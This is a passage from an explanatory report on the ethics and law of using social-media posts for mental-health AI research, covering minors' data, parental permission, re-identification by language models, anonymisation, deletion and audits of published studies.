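The same section is much stricter about research in which a researcher may interact with children. Observing children's public behaviour can be exempt only if the researcher takes no part in it, and surveys and interviews with children are not exempt at all. A researcher would normally need a board's approval, Chloe's assent and a parent's permission to ask her three questions about her mood, but may need none of these to download three years of her posts.

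This difference predates language models. *Are the exemptions different for research involving children?*, an archived government answer about the previous version of the rule, explains that five of its six exemptions applied equally to children and adults, while the one for surveys and observation did not. The distinction makes some sense, because a stranger's questions can upset or pressure a child in a way that reading an old record cannot. But a depression score can harm a child who has no contact with the researcher and never learns that the score exists.

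Universities can set stricter rules. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Research with Children as Subjects* requires researchers to get the child's assent and a parent's consent "in all cases", including exempt research. Taken literally, this would rule out most scraping of teenage forums. Another university's policy, *K. Research with Children*, treats studies of existing data on children as exempt if the sources are publicly available, but also requires the child's assent.

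### Why COPPA rarely binds researchers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main US law on children's data. It requires websites and online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the law applies to operators of services directed to children under 13 and to operators who actually know they are collecting data from children under 13.

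A university that scrapes a forum falls outside this definition because it does not run the forum, and COPPA only covers services run for commercial purposes. A company that scrapes someone else's site is usually outside it too, but could be covered if it knowingly placed its own tracking code on a children's site. COPPA does not protect Chloe even against the platform, because she is over 12.

The law still affects which posts researchers can get. The 2025 amendments require separate parental consent before an operator shares a child's data with third parties, and operators had to comply fully by 22 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *New COPPA rules take effect June 23 2025 with major advertising changes*. The FTC does not regard AI training as integral to a service, so a platform needs that consent before it passes on posts for this purpose if it knows the child is under 13. Many platforms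 avoid the problem by banning children under 13. Those who join anyway have to give a false age, so a dataset will record them as teenagers or adults.

In California, a business that knows Chloe is under 16 may not sell her personal information unless someone opts in, which she can do herself from age 13. As with Ben, this probably protects a score that a company infers from her posts, but not the posts themselves.

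| Rule | Who counts as a child | Does it protect Chloe from someone who scrapes her forum? |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 8** | Under 16, or a lower national limit of at least 13 | No, it covers consent to online services |
| **GDPR Article 6(1)(f)** | Not defined, but usually read as under 18 | Yes, if the scraper relies on legitimate interest |
| **EDPB draft on scraping** | "Minors", without an age | Yes, if the scraper is a private developer of generative AI |
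| **Subpart D** | Anyone too young to consent to the study's procedures | Rarely, because of the exemption for public data |
| **COPPA** | Under 13 | No |

### Finding out who is a minor

All of these rules assume that the researcher knows each user's age. Public posts seldom reveal it, and a researcher couldn't tell from Chloe's pseudonym that she is 15.

A researcher could estimate ages with a model such as GraphProfiler, but protecting Chloe this way would require another inference about her. Age is not special-category data under the GDPR, yet adding "probably 15" to a username from her forum would help create a list of LGBTQ children, which would be more dangerous than the posts alone if it leaked.

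*The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* (Daly, 2026) describes the same problem in a bill before the US Senate. A service that has to protect only some users' information must collect more data to find out which users those are.

A settlement with US states requires Meta to check or estimate the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the places that joined, within a year of the settlement's effective date. The states had accused Meta of designing harmful features on the two platforms that drive compulsive use, which Meta denies. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), 51 attorneys general joined the settlement. A federal judge entered it as a judgment on 26 August 2026.

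ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains how accurate these checks must be. The settlement limits the share of real teenagers whom a method may mistake for adults:

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% |

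If 1,000 people aged 13 to 15 used a service, a method that barely met the 5% limit would classify 50 of them as adults. Older teenagers are harder to identify as minors. New York's rule, due to take effect on 25 January 2027, allows error rates of 0.1% for children aged seven and under but 15% for 17-year-olds.

A researcher who has only posts would probably judge age less accurately than commercial methods, which can use a photograph of the user's face or an identity document. But ComplexDiscovery cites Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who points out that an estimate of "15 to 19" is useless to a platform that needs to know whether someone is 18. She also writes that systems that estimate age from faces are more likely to misclassify transgender and non-binary people, who are among the members of Chloe's forum.

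Meta also needs children's data to build a model that recognises children under 13. It agreed to develop one on condition that the attorneys general give up certain child-privacy claims over the data it uses to build it. That concession does not cover advertising, bind the FTC, or protect other companies that want to build age detectors.

Meta's settlement could change which posts researchers can collect and whom they count as minors. Meta will remove the accounts of users it believes are under 13, so their posts should disappear from new collections, though not from old archives. Meta can also keep the result of each age check, because the settlement's deletion rules do not cover it. If Meta shared these results, researchers could exclude minors without estimating anybody's age. But the "teen" group will also contain adults, because Meta must treat new users as teenagers if their age has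 not been checked within two weeks, whatever age they give (EFF, *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement*, 2026). EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the settlement, adds that the settlement does not limit how many adults an age-check method may mistake for minors.

National age limits have a similar effect. In December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms, including Reddit and X, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. As a result, new datasets should contain fewer posts by younger teenagers, and the posts they do contain will often come from teenagers who passed as adults. Researchers who trust the platform's age limit will treat these posts as adult data.

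The simplest approach is to give everyone the protection owed to a 15-year-old, so researchers don't need to know anyone's age. This suits a study of monthly averages, where researchers can discard usernames and never contact anybody. It is more restrictive for teams that want to train a model on detailed histories or judge individuals. Those teams can at least skip forums meant for teenagers and drop accounts that state an age under 18. These steps miss many minors, but they don't require the team to infer anything new about them.

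### Asking Chloe's parents

Asking for parental permission could harm Chloe, even though it is meant to protect children. A researcher would have to find out who she is to contact her parents, and then tell them which forum the study covers, which might reveal her sexual orientation. A form that Chloe passed on herself could reveal it too. A form that mentioned only "a study of online behaviour" might keep her secret, but her parents would not know what they were agreeing to.

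Many parents of LGBTQ teenagers are supportive and might notice risks that their child would overlook, but a researcher can't tell from a forum which parents these are. If the researcher wrongly assumes that Chloe's parents are supportive, Chloe could face punishment or lose her home, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

The threat of disclosure can harm minors even if nothing is disclosed. The Center for HIV Law and Policy (2014) summarises an article by Gilbert, who argues that minors are especially likely to avoid health care if they fear that facts such as their sexual orientation will come out, and that courts should count the harm done by the threat alone. Members of Chloe's forum might similarly stop asking for help there if they heard that researchers were writing to parents.

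The waiver in section 46.408(c) is the best American answer. A board could reasonably conclude that parental permission does not protect teenagers who have not come out at home. The substitute protection might be an independent adviser whom participants can contact, or a few questions that check whether each teenager has understood the study. *Research Involving Children*, archived guidance from the National Institutes of Health, says that a board can also use the ordinary grounds for waiving consent. Emory University's *Waiver of Parental Permission* notes that the Food and Drug Administration's rules have no equivalent of section 46.408(c), which could matter to a company that wanted to test a depression detector on teenagers as a medical device.

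Waiving the parents' permission does not by itself remove the need for the child's assent, so a researcher would still have to ask Chloe, in private and in language she understands. The danger of contacting her parents is a good reason not to ask them, but it does not justify scraping her forum without asking her.

Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A helpline could rely on this for a service that teenagers sign up for themselves, but a laboratory that studies teenagers without their knowledge could not.

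Researchers who rely on a national research law instead of consent may still have to inform Chloe. A private message to her username would reach her without going through her parents, as long as it didn't reveal anything sensitive about her to someone looking over her shoulder. It could mention "a website you use" and link to a page with the details.

### Children whose parents post about them

Some children appear in health datasets without having posted anything themselves. *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy* (Whelan, 2026) uses the term "health sharenting" for parents' posts about their children's physical or mental illnesses. Whelan describes an eight-year-old girl whose eating disorder makes her avoid most foods. The girl liked recording videos of herself trying new foods to send to her doctor or therapist. Her mother opened an Instagram account to share the videos with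 relatives and friends, but most of its followers are now strangers.

The account has done some good. The mother says people thank her for raising awareness, and messages from others with similar problems help the girl not to "feel so alone". But some of the videos show her distressed, and she is too young to judge how their being public may affect her at 18. Whelan argues for a presumption of privacy between parents and children. Steinberg's *Beyond Sharenting* (2026) proposes that the state step in when parents' online conduct harms a child, as it does when they cause harm offline.

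Both discuss what parents do, and AI analysis adds another party. A mother might post a video to find other families with the same problem. A researcher can turn that video into a label, and a model trained on many such labels could then estimate the illnesses of children whose parents never mentioned any. Jin and colleagues took some of their labels from relatives' posts. There is a case for using these posts, because young children cannot describe their own diagnoses online and a dataset without such posts would mainly represent older people, but the children in them had no say.

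Filtering out young users does not remove parents' posts about their children, because parents are adults. A team would have to find these posts and remove them, or at least avoid using them to label anyone.

In Europe, the exception for data made public does not cover a parent's post about a child, because the child did not publish it. The exception depends on the intention of the person the data describes, so it would stretch the exception too far to count the post as the child's own just because parents make most decisions for young children. Allowing a parent to decide for a child makes sense only if the parent is acting for the child, and a parent who posts may also want support, followers or advertising income.

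American law protects these children less. COPPA covers information that services collect from children, not what adults write about them. A parent's post does not count as permission for research under Subpart D, where permission means agreeing to let the child take part in a study. But researchers do not need permission under the exemption for public data, which applies regardless of who made the data public.

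### The case for including minors

Excluding minors from research has drawbacks. Many mental illnesses begin in adolescence, and LGBTQ teenagers report suicide attempts more often than other teenagers. A model trained on adults' posts may misclassify teenagers' posts, for example by flagging a dark joke as a plan or missing real distress expressed in slang that was rare in its training data. Some American schools already use software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, so excluding minors from studies does not prevent such tools from being used on them.

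Many datasets described as excluding minors probably contain some whom the researchers failed to recognise. The researchers then use these children's posts but cannot check whether the model works for them, because they don't know which users are minors.

The surveys described earlier mostly asked adults. Ford and colleagues accepted British respondents from the age of 16, which would still have excluded Chloe. It is therefore unclear whether teenagers would object to this kind of analysis more than adults do, or less. A team that wants to study a teenage forum could start by asking its members and moderators.

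The need to test tools on minors is a better reason to recruit young volunteers than to scrape minors' posts, because testing a model takes much less data than training one. A group of 300 teenage volunteers who were not depressed would be enough to clearly distinguish a model that wrongly flagged 20% of them from one that wrongly flagged 10%. Researchers could also ask the volunteers how they were feeling, which would give more accurate labels than guessing from the name of a forum.

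A study that required a parent's signature would probably lose teenagers like Chloe, and the tool would remain untested on a group at particular risk. This is a strong reason for an ethics board to waive parental permission and let the researchers ask the teenagers directly.

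## Removing names, re-identification and withdrawal

Researchers who analyse public posts usually remove usernames before they share data or publish results, and many then call the data anonymous. *MindSET* (2025), which presents a mental-health dataset drawn from Reddit, describes its user identifiers as "fully anonymized". The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so anyone who holds it needs no legal basis or Article 9 exception and does not have to inform the people it came from. But data can still be personal after names are removed.

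### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

Suppose a laboratory holds 300 of Ana's posts. It could delete only her username, or it could pseudonymise the posts by replacing her username with a code such as "user 4471" and storing the key separately. Neither step makes the posts anonymous if somebody could still work out who wrote them.

If pseudonymised posts leak, they do less damage as long as the key doesn't leak too. But the code that replaces Ana's name also keeps her posts together, and 300 posts reveal far more than one. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* similarly says that pseudonymisation can protect confidentiality while making records easier to link.

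The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July and open for comments until 30 October, set out a test for anonymity. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. Data are anonymous only if the risk of this is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. A controller can normally disregard methods of identification that are impossible or illegal, or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

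The EDPB gives three criteria for checking a dataset:

1. **No record isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
2. **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
3. **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

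Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, the controller has to investigate whether anyone could actually single a person out.

Ana's 300 posts fail the first two criteria even without her username, because nobody else has written the same 300 posts and the originals are still on Reddit. A chart of monthly averages would normally pass for a large forum but might not for one with five members, because if all five score "severe", the chart reveals something about each of them. Being in a dataset can also be revealing, since anyone who can tell that Chloe's posts are in a collection from an LGBTQ forum learns something about her without reading them.

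The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The CJEU confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), a case about coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy. The ruling helps hospitals more than social-media researchers. If a hospital sends coded records to an institute and keeps the key, the institute may have no way to identify the patients. But anyone who has the text of a public post can search for the original.

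A team also can't use anonymisation to justify how it got the data. Stripping names from health data is itself a use of health data, so it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

### From a quotation to an account

Suppose Ana writes on a depression forum, "My psychiatrist retired the same week my greyhound died." A researcher quotes the sentence in a paper and attributes it to "a forum member". A reader who searches for the sentence online may find the original post and Ana's username. Other posts under that username mention her town, her running club and her job at a primary school. No single fact identifies her, but a colleague who read them all would know who she was.

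Several researchers have tested how often quotations can be traced like this. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) examined 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that used Twitter data. Eighty-one quoted at least one tweet, and for 68 of those the team found the account of at least one person quoted. Only one of the 112 papers reported getting consent to disclose identifying information. The quotations added little, because all the papers were about populations, not individuals.

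Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tried to find the sources of quotations in papers that had disguised them. Three papers had removed usernames but kept the wording, and Reagle found 38 of their 41 sources. Another 19 claimed to have reworded their quotations, and Reagle found at least one source in 11 of them. One paper had only added an adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and others had left quotations verbatim by mistake during revision.

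Reagle chose the papers partly by searching for ones that discussed disguise, so the failure rate may not hold for Reddit research in general. Reagle also looked only for the posts and didn't try to find out who had written them. But pseudonymous users can suffer harassment or have to abandon an account they have used for years, even if nobody learns their names.

Researchers still often quote posts verbatim. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* reviewed 108 health studies and found that 76 quoted posts, and 52 of those used only verbatim quotes. Only four studies included usernames or pseudonyms, which suggests that most researchers knew names were a risk but fewer realised that quoted wording could also identify people.

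### What language models infer and link

Language models can infer personal details from what someone writes, even if nobody can search for the exact words. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The best model's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one illustration, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne, and the model named the city.

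"Right" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had labelled the profiles by reading them and sometimes searching the web. They did not check the labels with the Reddit users. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal the attributes being inferred, which did not include health. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people can make these inferences too, so models mainly speed them up. But speed matters, and Staab and colleagues estimate that the models were about 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost.

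Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could go beyond inferring someone's age and city and identify them. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A model with web access then correctly named 226 of them (67%), wrongly named 25, and declined to answer in most other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

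The team also tested whether models could match two sets of posts by the same person:

| Test | Share of people correctly matched | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users' earlier posts matched to their posts at least a year later | About a third | 99% |
| Reddit users' film reviews matched across different film forums | 2.8% | 99% |
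| The same film reviews, with a lower bar for declaring a match | 8.5% | 90% |

An older method that did not use language models matched almost nobody at these levels of accuracy. In the film results, people who had written more were easier to match. At the lower accuracy level, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

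These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful user. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than an open account and a secret one would. Everyone in the main tests also had a match, which would not be true on a real platform. But Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its matches correct.

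Chloe's pseudonym protects her from a classmate who glances at the forum, but less well from someone who uses a model to compare her posts with a list of pupils' public accounts. If she mentions the same band and knee injury and complains about the same chemistry teacher under her own name elsewhere, the model might connect the two accounts.

These results also affect the legal test, because a laboratory can hardly argue that identification takes disproportionate effort if it costs a few dollars per person. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even cheaper and warns that data that are anonymous today can become personal again. It also advises controllers not to rely on the argument that nobody would want to identify the people in their data.

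### Defences and what they cost

Paraphrasing works if researchers do it thoroughly and then search for the original post themselves. One researcher Reagle interviewed swaps synonyms and rephrases until searches no longer lead to the source, and Reagle could not find any of the eight sources in that researcher's paper. Disguise also worked better in papers that drew on a dozen or more forums or did not name the forums they used.

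Rewording posts to hide their sources can change their meaning. Another paper had replaced everyday phrases with clinical terms, which happened to hide its sources well. In one example, "shortness of breath" became "edema" or "dyspnea". Dyspnea does mean shortness of breath, but edema is swelling. An error like this may mislead someone reading a quotation, and thousands of them in a training set could cause a model to make mistakes.

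For whole datasets, teams need software. Staab and colleagues ran their comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, names, dates and similar details. The best model's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with no place names. The tool helped most where people had stated a fact outright and least where the model had to infer it from hints. If the same holds for health, such a tool could remove Ana's statement of her diagnosis but leave most of the clues about Ben.

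Newer tools rewrite the text instead of blanking parts of it. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes one that repeatedly revises a text, testing it against a simulated attacker, and another that steers the attacker towards a wrong answer. Planting false clues is a problem in health research because age and sex affect how researchers interpret symptoms.

A team could also drop the codes that link each person's posts, so that one person's 300 posts become 300 separate entries. This makes the person harder to identify but can make a model's evaluation misleading. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used diary entries by 20 people to predict how severe their post-traumatic stress was on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers divided the entries at random between training and testing, the model's average error was 0.52, better than the 0.66 from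 always guessing the average. When they tested it on people it had never seen, its error was 0.76, worse than the 0.62 from guessing. A team without codes could have run only the first test, and would have wrongly concluded that the model worked.

Restricted access avoids these losses because it leaves the text unchanged. The diaries came from a larger study of 238 people, who had all consented, and the researchers kept them in secured storage that only certain people could use. Restricting access makes it harder for other scientists to check the results. It also protects public posts less well than diaries, because the posts remain online. But it does protect the information the researchers have added, such as a depression score or a list of who belongs to which group. That information is often the most harmful part, so restricting access is worthwhile even when anyone can read the posts.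 However, the EDPB does not accept that access controls or contracts alone make data anonymous.

Synthetic posts, which a model writes to resemble real ones, may protect people's privacy, but how well they do so depends on what the model starts from. SKW Schwarz's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Web Scraping in the Context of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the European Data Protection Board wants developers to consider synthetic data before they scrape anything. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, started from profiles in a national health survey and had one model play each person in a conversation with another model. Of the 240 conversations, 239 exposed at least one sensitive fact about the invented speaker's mental health, a test that would have been risky with real patients.

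The risk of re-identification is greater when the generator imitates real posts, particularly several by the same person. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this risk across everything they release from an account, because texts that look safe individually can together form a recognisable profile. The chatbot characters in the 2025 eRisk contest could carry this risk, since each was based on one user's history.

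Synthetic posts also contain only what the generator has learned about how people write. The synthetic conversations by Wang and colleagues matched real counselling transcripts in how much people disclosed overall, but a depression detector trained on them might still fail on real teenagers. Synthetic posts are good enough for developing and debugging a system, but developers need to test it on real posts, preferably from volunteers, before anyone uses it on people.

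### After Ana deletes her post

Suppose Ana regrets her post about the psychiatrist and deletes it. She has made it fairly clear that she no longer wants strangers to read it, though she has not legally withdrawn consent, because she never gave any. By then an archive has copied the post, a laboratory has put it in a dataset, and a company has trained a model on that dataset.

The archive may keep its copy indefinitely. Reagle found that four of the papers quoted posts that users had deleted from Reddit. Researchers often download archives long after people wrote the posts. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) used Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023, downloaded in August 2024. It excluded users whose accounts had been deleted, but that would not necessarily exclude a post by someone like Ana, who deleted the post but kept her account. The archive's operator can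 easily delete the post if she asks, but she has to know that the archive exists.

The laboratory can also delete Ana's post if it can find it, but pseudonymising makes the post harder to find. If the laboratory has destroyed the key, it can't look up her username, so she would have to supply the wording or date of her post, which she may no longer have. If she asks for erasure, the laboratory can seldom refuse on the ground that it would seriously impair the study, because losing one person out of thousands rarely does.

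If the laboratory has shared the dataset, the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The laboratory can do this if the recipients are five universities that signed an agreement, but not if anyone could download the file without giving a name. One solution is to share only the posts' reference numbers, so that every new user has to fetch the text from the platform and won't get deleted posts. The dataset shrinks as posts are deleted, however, and nobody can repeat the original analysis exactly.

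Researchers can also check for deletions themselves. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* suggests checking before publication that every quoted post still exists, and removing any that don't. A team could do the same just before it trains a model, because Ana's post would be harder to remove afterwards.

### What stays in a trained model

A trained model is normally a very large set of numbers, not a folder of posts, and training adjusts those numbers a little with each piece of text. The resulting model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, which is called memorisation. Research cited by Staab and colleagues found that memorisation is more common in larger models and for passages that appear more often in the training data. A model is therefore less likely to reproduce a post that Ana wrote once than one that other users copied. The risk is higher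 if a company trains a model repeatedly on a small collection of posts from her forum.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract data about the people in its training data, or obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident. A model designed to provide information about those people, such as a chatbot trained to imitate one of them, is not anonymous. For other models, the developer must provide evidence of anonymity, such as the results of attempts to extract training data.

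The 2026 draft on anonymisation suggests testing whether an inference depends on one person's data by comparing results with and without that data. A company could train two copies of its model, one with Ana's post and one without, and compare their answers to questions about her. If only the copy trained on her post mentions her psychiatrist, that information came from the post. If both copies associate her way of writing with depression, the association came from data about people in general. This test is practical for a small classifier, but training a large language model twice to check one post would be far too expensive.

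The only sure way to remove a post's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that post. A team with a small depression classifier could do this in hours, and could save up requests and retrain every few months. Retraining a large model is expensive, so its developer will usually try something cheaper, such as training the model further to "unlearn" a passage or adding a filter that blocks the passage from the output. A filter doesn't change the model, so it gives no protection if someone obtains the model without the filter. Unlearning can suppress a passage without erasing it, and later training sometimes brings it back.

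According to Opinion 28/2024, a regulator that finds a model was developed unlawfully can order the developer to erase the training data or, if necessary, the model. Jaiswal and a co-author voluntarily deleted both their autism model and its dataset. Deleting everything would usually be disproportionate when one person objects to a model built from thousands of people's posts.

Even if Ana's posts were completely removed from a model's training data, the model could still estimate her depression from the posts she leaves online. Staab and colleagues stress that memorisation only concerns text a model was trained on, whereas inference works on any text a user gives it. Ben would be in the same position even if all his posts were removed from every training set.

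Researchers who ask for consent can therefore promise to delete a person's posts and scores from their own files whenever that person asks. They should not promise that people can fully withdraw at any time, but they can give a date after which withdrawing will not change the trained model or published averages.

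## What language-model researchers do, measured against the rules

A published paper is often the only evidence outsiders have of how researchers treated the people whose posts they used. Several teams have read large numbers of these papers and counted how many mention consent, ethics review and similar matters.

### What the audits found

*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) examined 129 papers published between 2013 and 2022 that used machine learning and social-media data to predict mental illness. The team checked each paper for 13 practices. They gave credit for any mention of a practice, even an explanation of why the researchers had not followed it, so the figures measure how often researchers addressed the practices, not how often they followed them.

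| Practice | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Who was included in the data and who was left out | 96% |
| Hiding personal details in quotations and examples | 81% |
| Whether the data were public or private | 71% |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| Consent, or why the researchers did not seek it | 24% |
| How the researchers stored the data | 9% |
| A plan to tell the people studied, or their communities, about the results | 8% |

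Researchers were most open about the details needed to repeat their experiments, and said much less about their dealings with the people who wrote the posts. The average paper covered 5.3 of the 13 practices in 2013 and 6.8 in 2021 and 2022. At that rate, the average would not reach three quarters of the list until 2031.

Some papers used their ethics section to dismiss the subject. One stated that its public dataset and its methods "do not involve any ethical or moral issues". Several others, published between 2015 and 2022, argued that asking social-media users to take part could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no support for this argument and pointed out that consent normally protects people from coercion. A message from a university might upset someone who has just posted about suicide, but researchers could contact users through a forum's moderators instead.

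More than a third of the papers reused a dataset that someone else had collected. Many of these cited the dataset without explaining how the researchers had stored or shared it. Each team can assume that an earlier one dealt with consent, much as Xandr left consent to Grindr.

*Studying Reddit* (Proferes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 727 studies from many fields that used Reddit data. Only 14% mentioned ethics review. Apart from surveys and interviews, most of those were reported as exempt, and it was often unclear whether a board or the researchers had decided this. Only 6% mentioned seeking consent, and most of those were surveys or interviews. Yet many of the studies dealt with sensitive subjects, including 26 that used posts from r/depression and 20 from r/SuicideWatch. Researchers appeared to have shared only eight of the papers with the forums that supplied the data.

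Many journals do not expect authors to mention ethics review, so some of the studies that don't mention it may still have gone through it. Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Remember the Human* by choosing 134 Reddit papers that did discuss ethics. They still found gaps, but a sample chosen this way cannot show how common such discussion is. Bleuze's 2026 review of language models that predict mental illness examines bias and clinical usefulness, not consent. The best figures on consent therefore stop in 2022, before most of the work with large language models.

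### Seven recent papers

Ethics statements from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether practice has changed. The seven papers compared here are only an illustration, because they are not a random sample and cannot show how common any practice is. Six of them use social-media posts:

- *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about using AI for mental-health support.
- *MindSET* contains posts by nearly 50,000 Reddit users who had stated a diagnosis, and by about 170,000 controls. Its creators removed posts about mental health, so that models would have to recognise illness from ordinary remarks. A model trained this way is designed to detect people like Ben.
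- Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people and several language models judge how distressed the writers of 1,198 Reddit posts were.
- Xu and colleagues built UMer, the system that fills in a depression questionnaire on a user's behalf.
- Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, describe their entry in a contest to track changes in people's mental state from post to post.
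- Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, collected 112,698 posts about chatbots and mental health from six platforms. They used Brandwatch, a commercial service that monitors social media, and had a language model record which condition each post mentioned.

The seventh paper, by Ganesan and colleagues, is included for contrast. It uses video diaries from volunteers, whom the researchers paid $5 per daily entry.

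In the tables, "not reported" means that the paper's main text and ethics statement do not mention the practice. The researchers may still have done it or described it in an appendix. For *Like a Therapist, But Not*, the tables cover only the ethics statement.

| Study | Consent from the people studied | Ethics board | Telling people about the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Like a Therapist, But Not*** | Not reported | Not reported | Researchers did not contact users |
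| ***MindSET*** | Admits that users may not have consented | Not reported | Researchers did not contact users |
| **Aquilina and colleagues** | Posts described as "publicly available" | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Xu and colleagues** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Buyanov and colleagues** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Li and colleagues** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
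| **Ganesan and colleagues** | Informed consent | Approved | Told before they joined |

| Study | Removing identifiers | Sharing data | Outside AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Like a Therapist, But Not*** | Will not release the text of posts | Post IDs and labels | Not reported |
| ***MindSET*** | Replaced usernames and IDs with random numbers, but did not scan the text | On request, under a data-use agreement | Not reported |
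| **Aquilina and colleagues** | Reworded quoted examples | Post IDs without the text | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
| **Xu and colleagues** | Not reported | Not reported; they obtained the data under eRisk's user agreement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 |
| **Buyanov and colleagues** | Not reported | Code only | None |
| **Li and colleagues** | Not reported | Not reported | GPT-4.1-mini |
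| **Ganesan and colleagues** | Not reported | Restricted access | Not reported |

None of the seven papers names a legal basis under data-protection law, and none of the six that use social-media posts reports checking whether the writers were minors.

### The largest gaps

The clearest gap is in telling people that their posts are being studied. In two of the papers, the researchers say they did not contact users and present this as a way of protecting them. This spares people unwanted messages, but it also means that Ana would never learn about the study and so could not object to it.

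The GDPR requires researchers to state their legal basis in a notice, but they don't have to state it in the paper. None of the six papers mentions a public notice. The GDPR may not apply to all of them, although it can cover researchers outside Europe who monitor the behaviour of people in Europe. It most clearly applies to *MindSET*, because some of its authors worked at the University of Amsterdam and at a German company.

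The papers also do not address children's privacy. If Chloe had posted in one of the forums these teams used, nothing in the papers suggests that anyone would have noticed her age. The *MindSET* team removed posts that Reddit marks as "over 18", but that label refers to the content, not the author's age. Aquilina and colleagues used two forums for parents, and one of the reworded examples in their paper is a father's post about his autistic three-year-old, whom screening authors by age would not have protected.

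Sending posts to outside AI companies is a newer problem that the older audits did not track. Xu and colleagues ran some versions of UMer through the companies' APIs, so those companies received people's whole posting histories. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data for a researcher needs a contract limiting what it may do with the data. The paper mentions no such contract, though one may exist.

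Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they gained little by using outside services. On the 2021 test set, a small model running on their own hardware put 45% of people in the correct severity band, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test set of this size, those differences amount to a handful of people. A researcher who has to show that a study uses only the data and services it needs would find it hard to defend using outside services for so small a gain. The team does say that UMer's summaries of users are themselves sensitive data, and it recommends that anyone who deploys such a system obtain informed consent "when applicable".

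These teams take removing identifiers more seriously than any other duty, but their methods are incomplete. The *MindSET* team did not scan its posts for personal details because the dataset was too large. Sharing post IDs instead of text respects later deletions, but an ID leads to the original post and its author's username. If a team publishes a distress label next to each ID, anyone can connect the label to an account.

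### How researchers could defend themselves

Most studies of public posts in the United States avoid full review, so a paper that mentions no review board may come from a team that did not need one. Researchers there could reasonably reply that they broke no rule by skipping review. European or state privacy law may still apply, however, and the lack of a review requirement does not explain why a team could not post a notice about its work.

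Aquilina and colleagues could also say that they answered every question on the checklist of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media, which accepted their paper for 2027. The paper includes the completed checklist, and one question is whether they discussed how they obtained consent from people whose data they used. They answered that the Reddit posts are publicly available and that the people who rated the posts gave informed consent. The raters also received $10 an hour, a content warning and a question about whether any post had upset them. The people who wrote the posts received none of this, although the study was about their distress.

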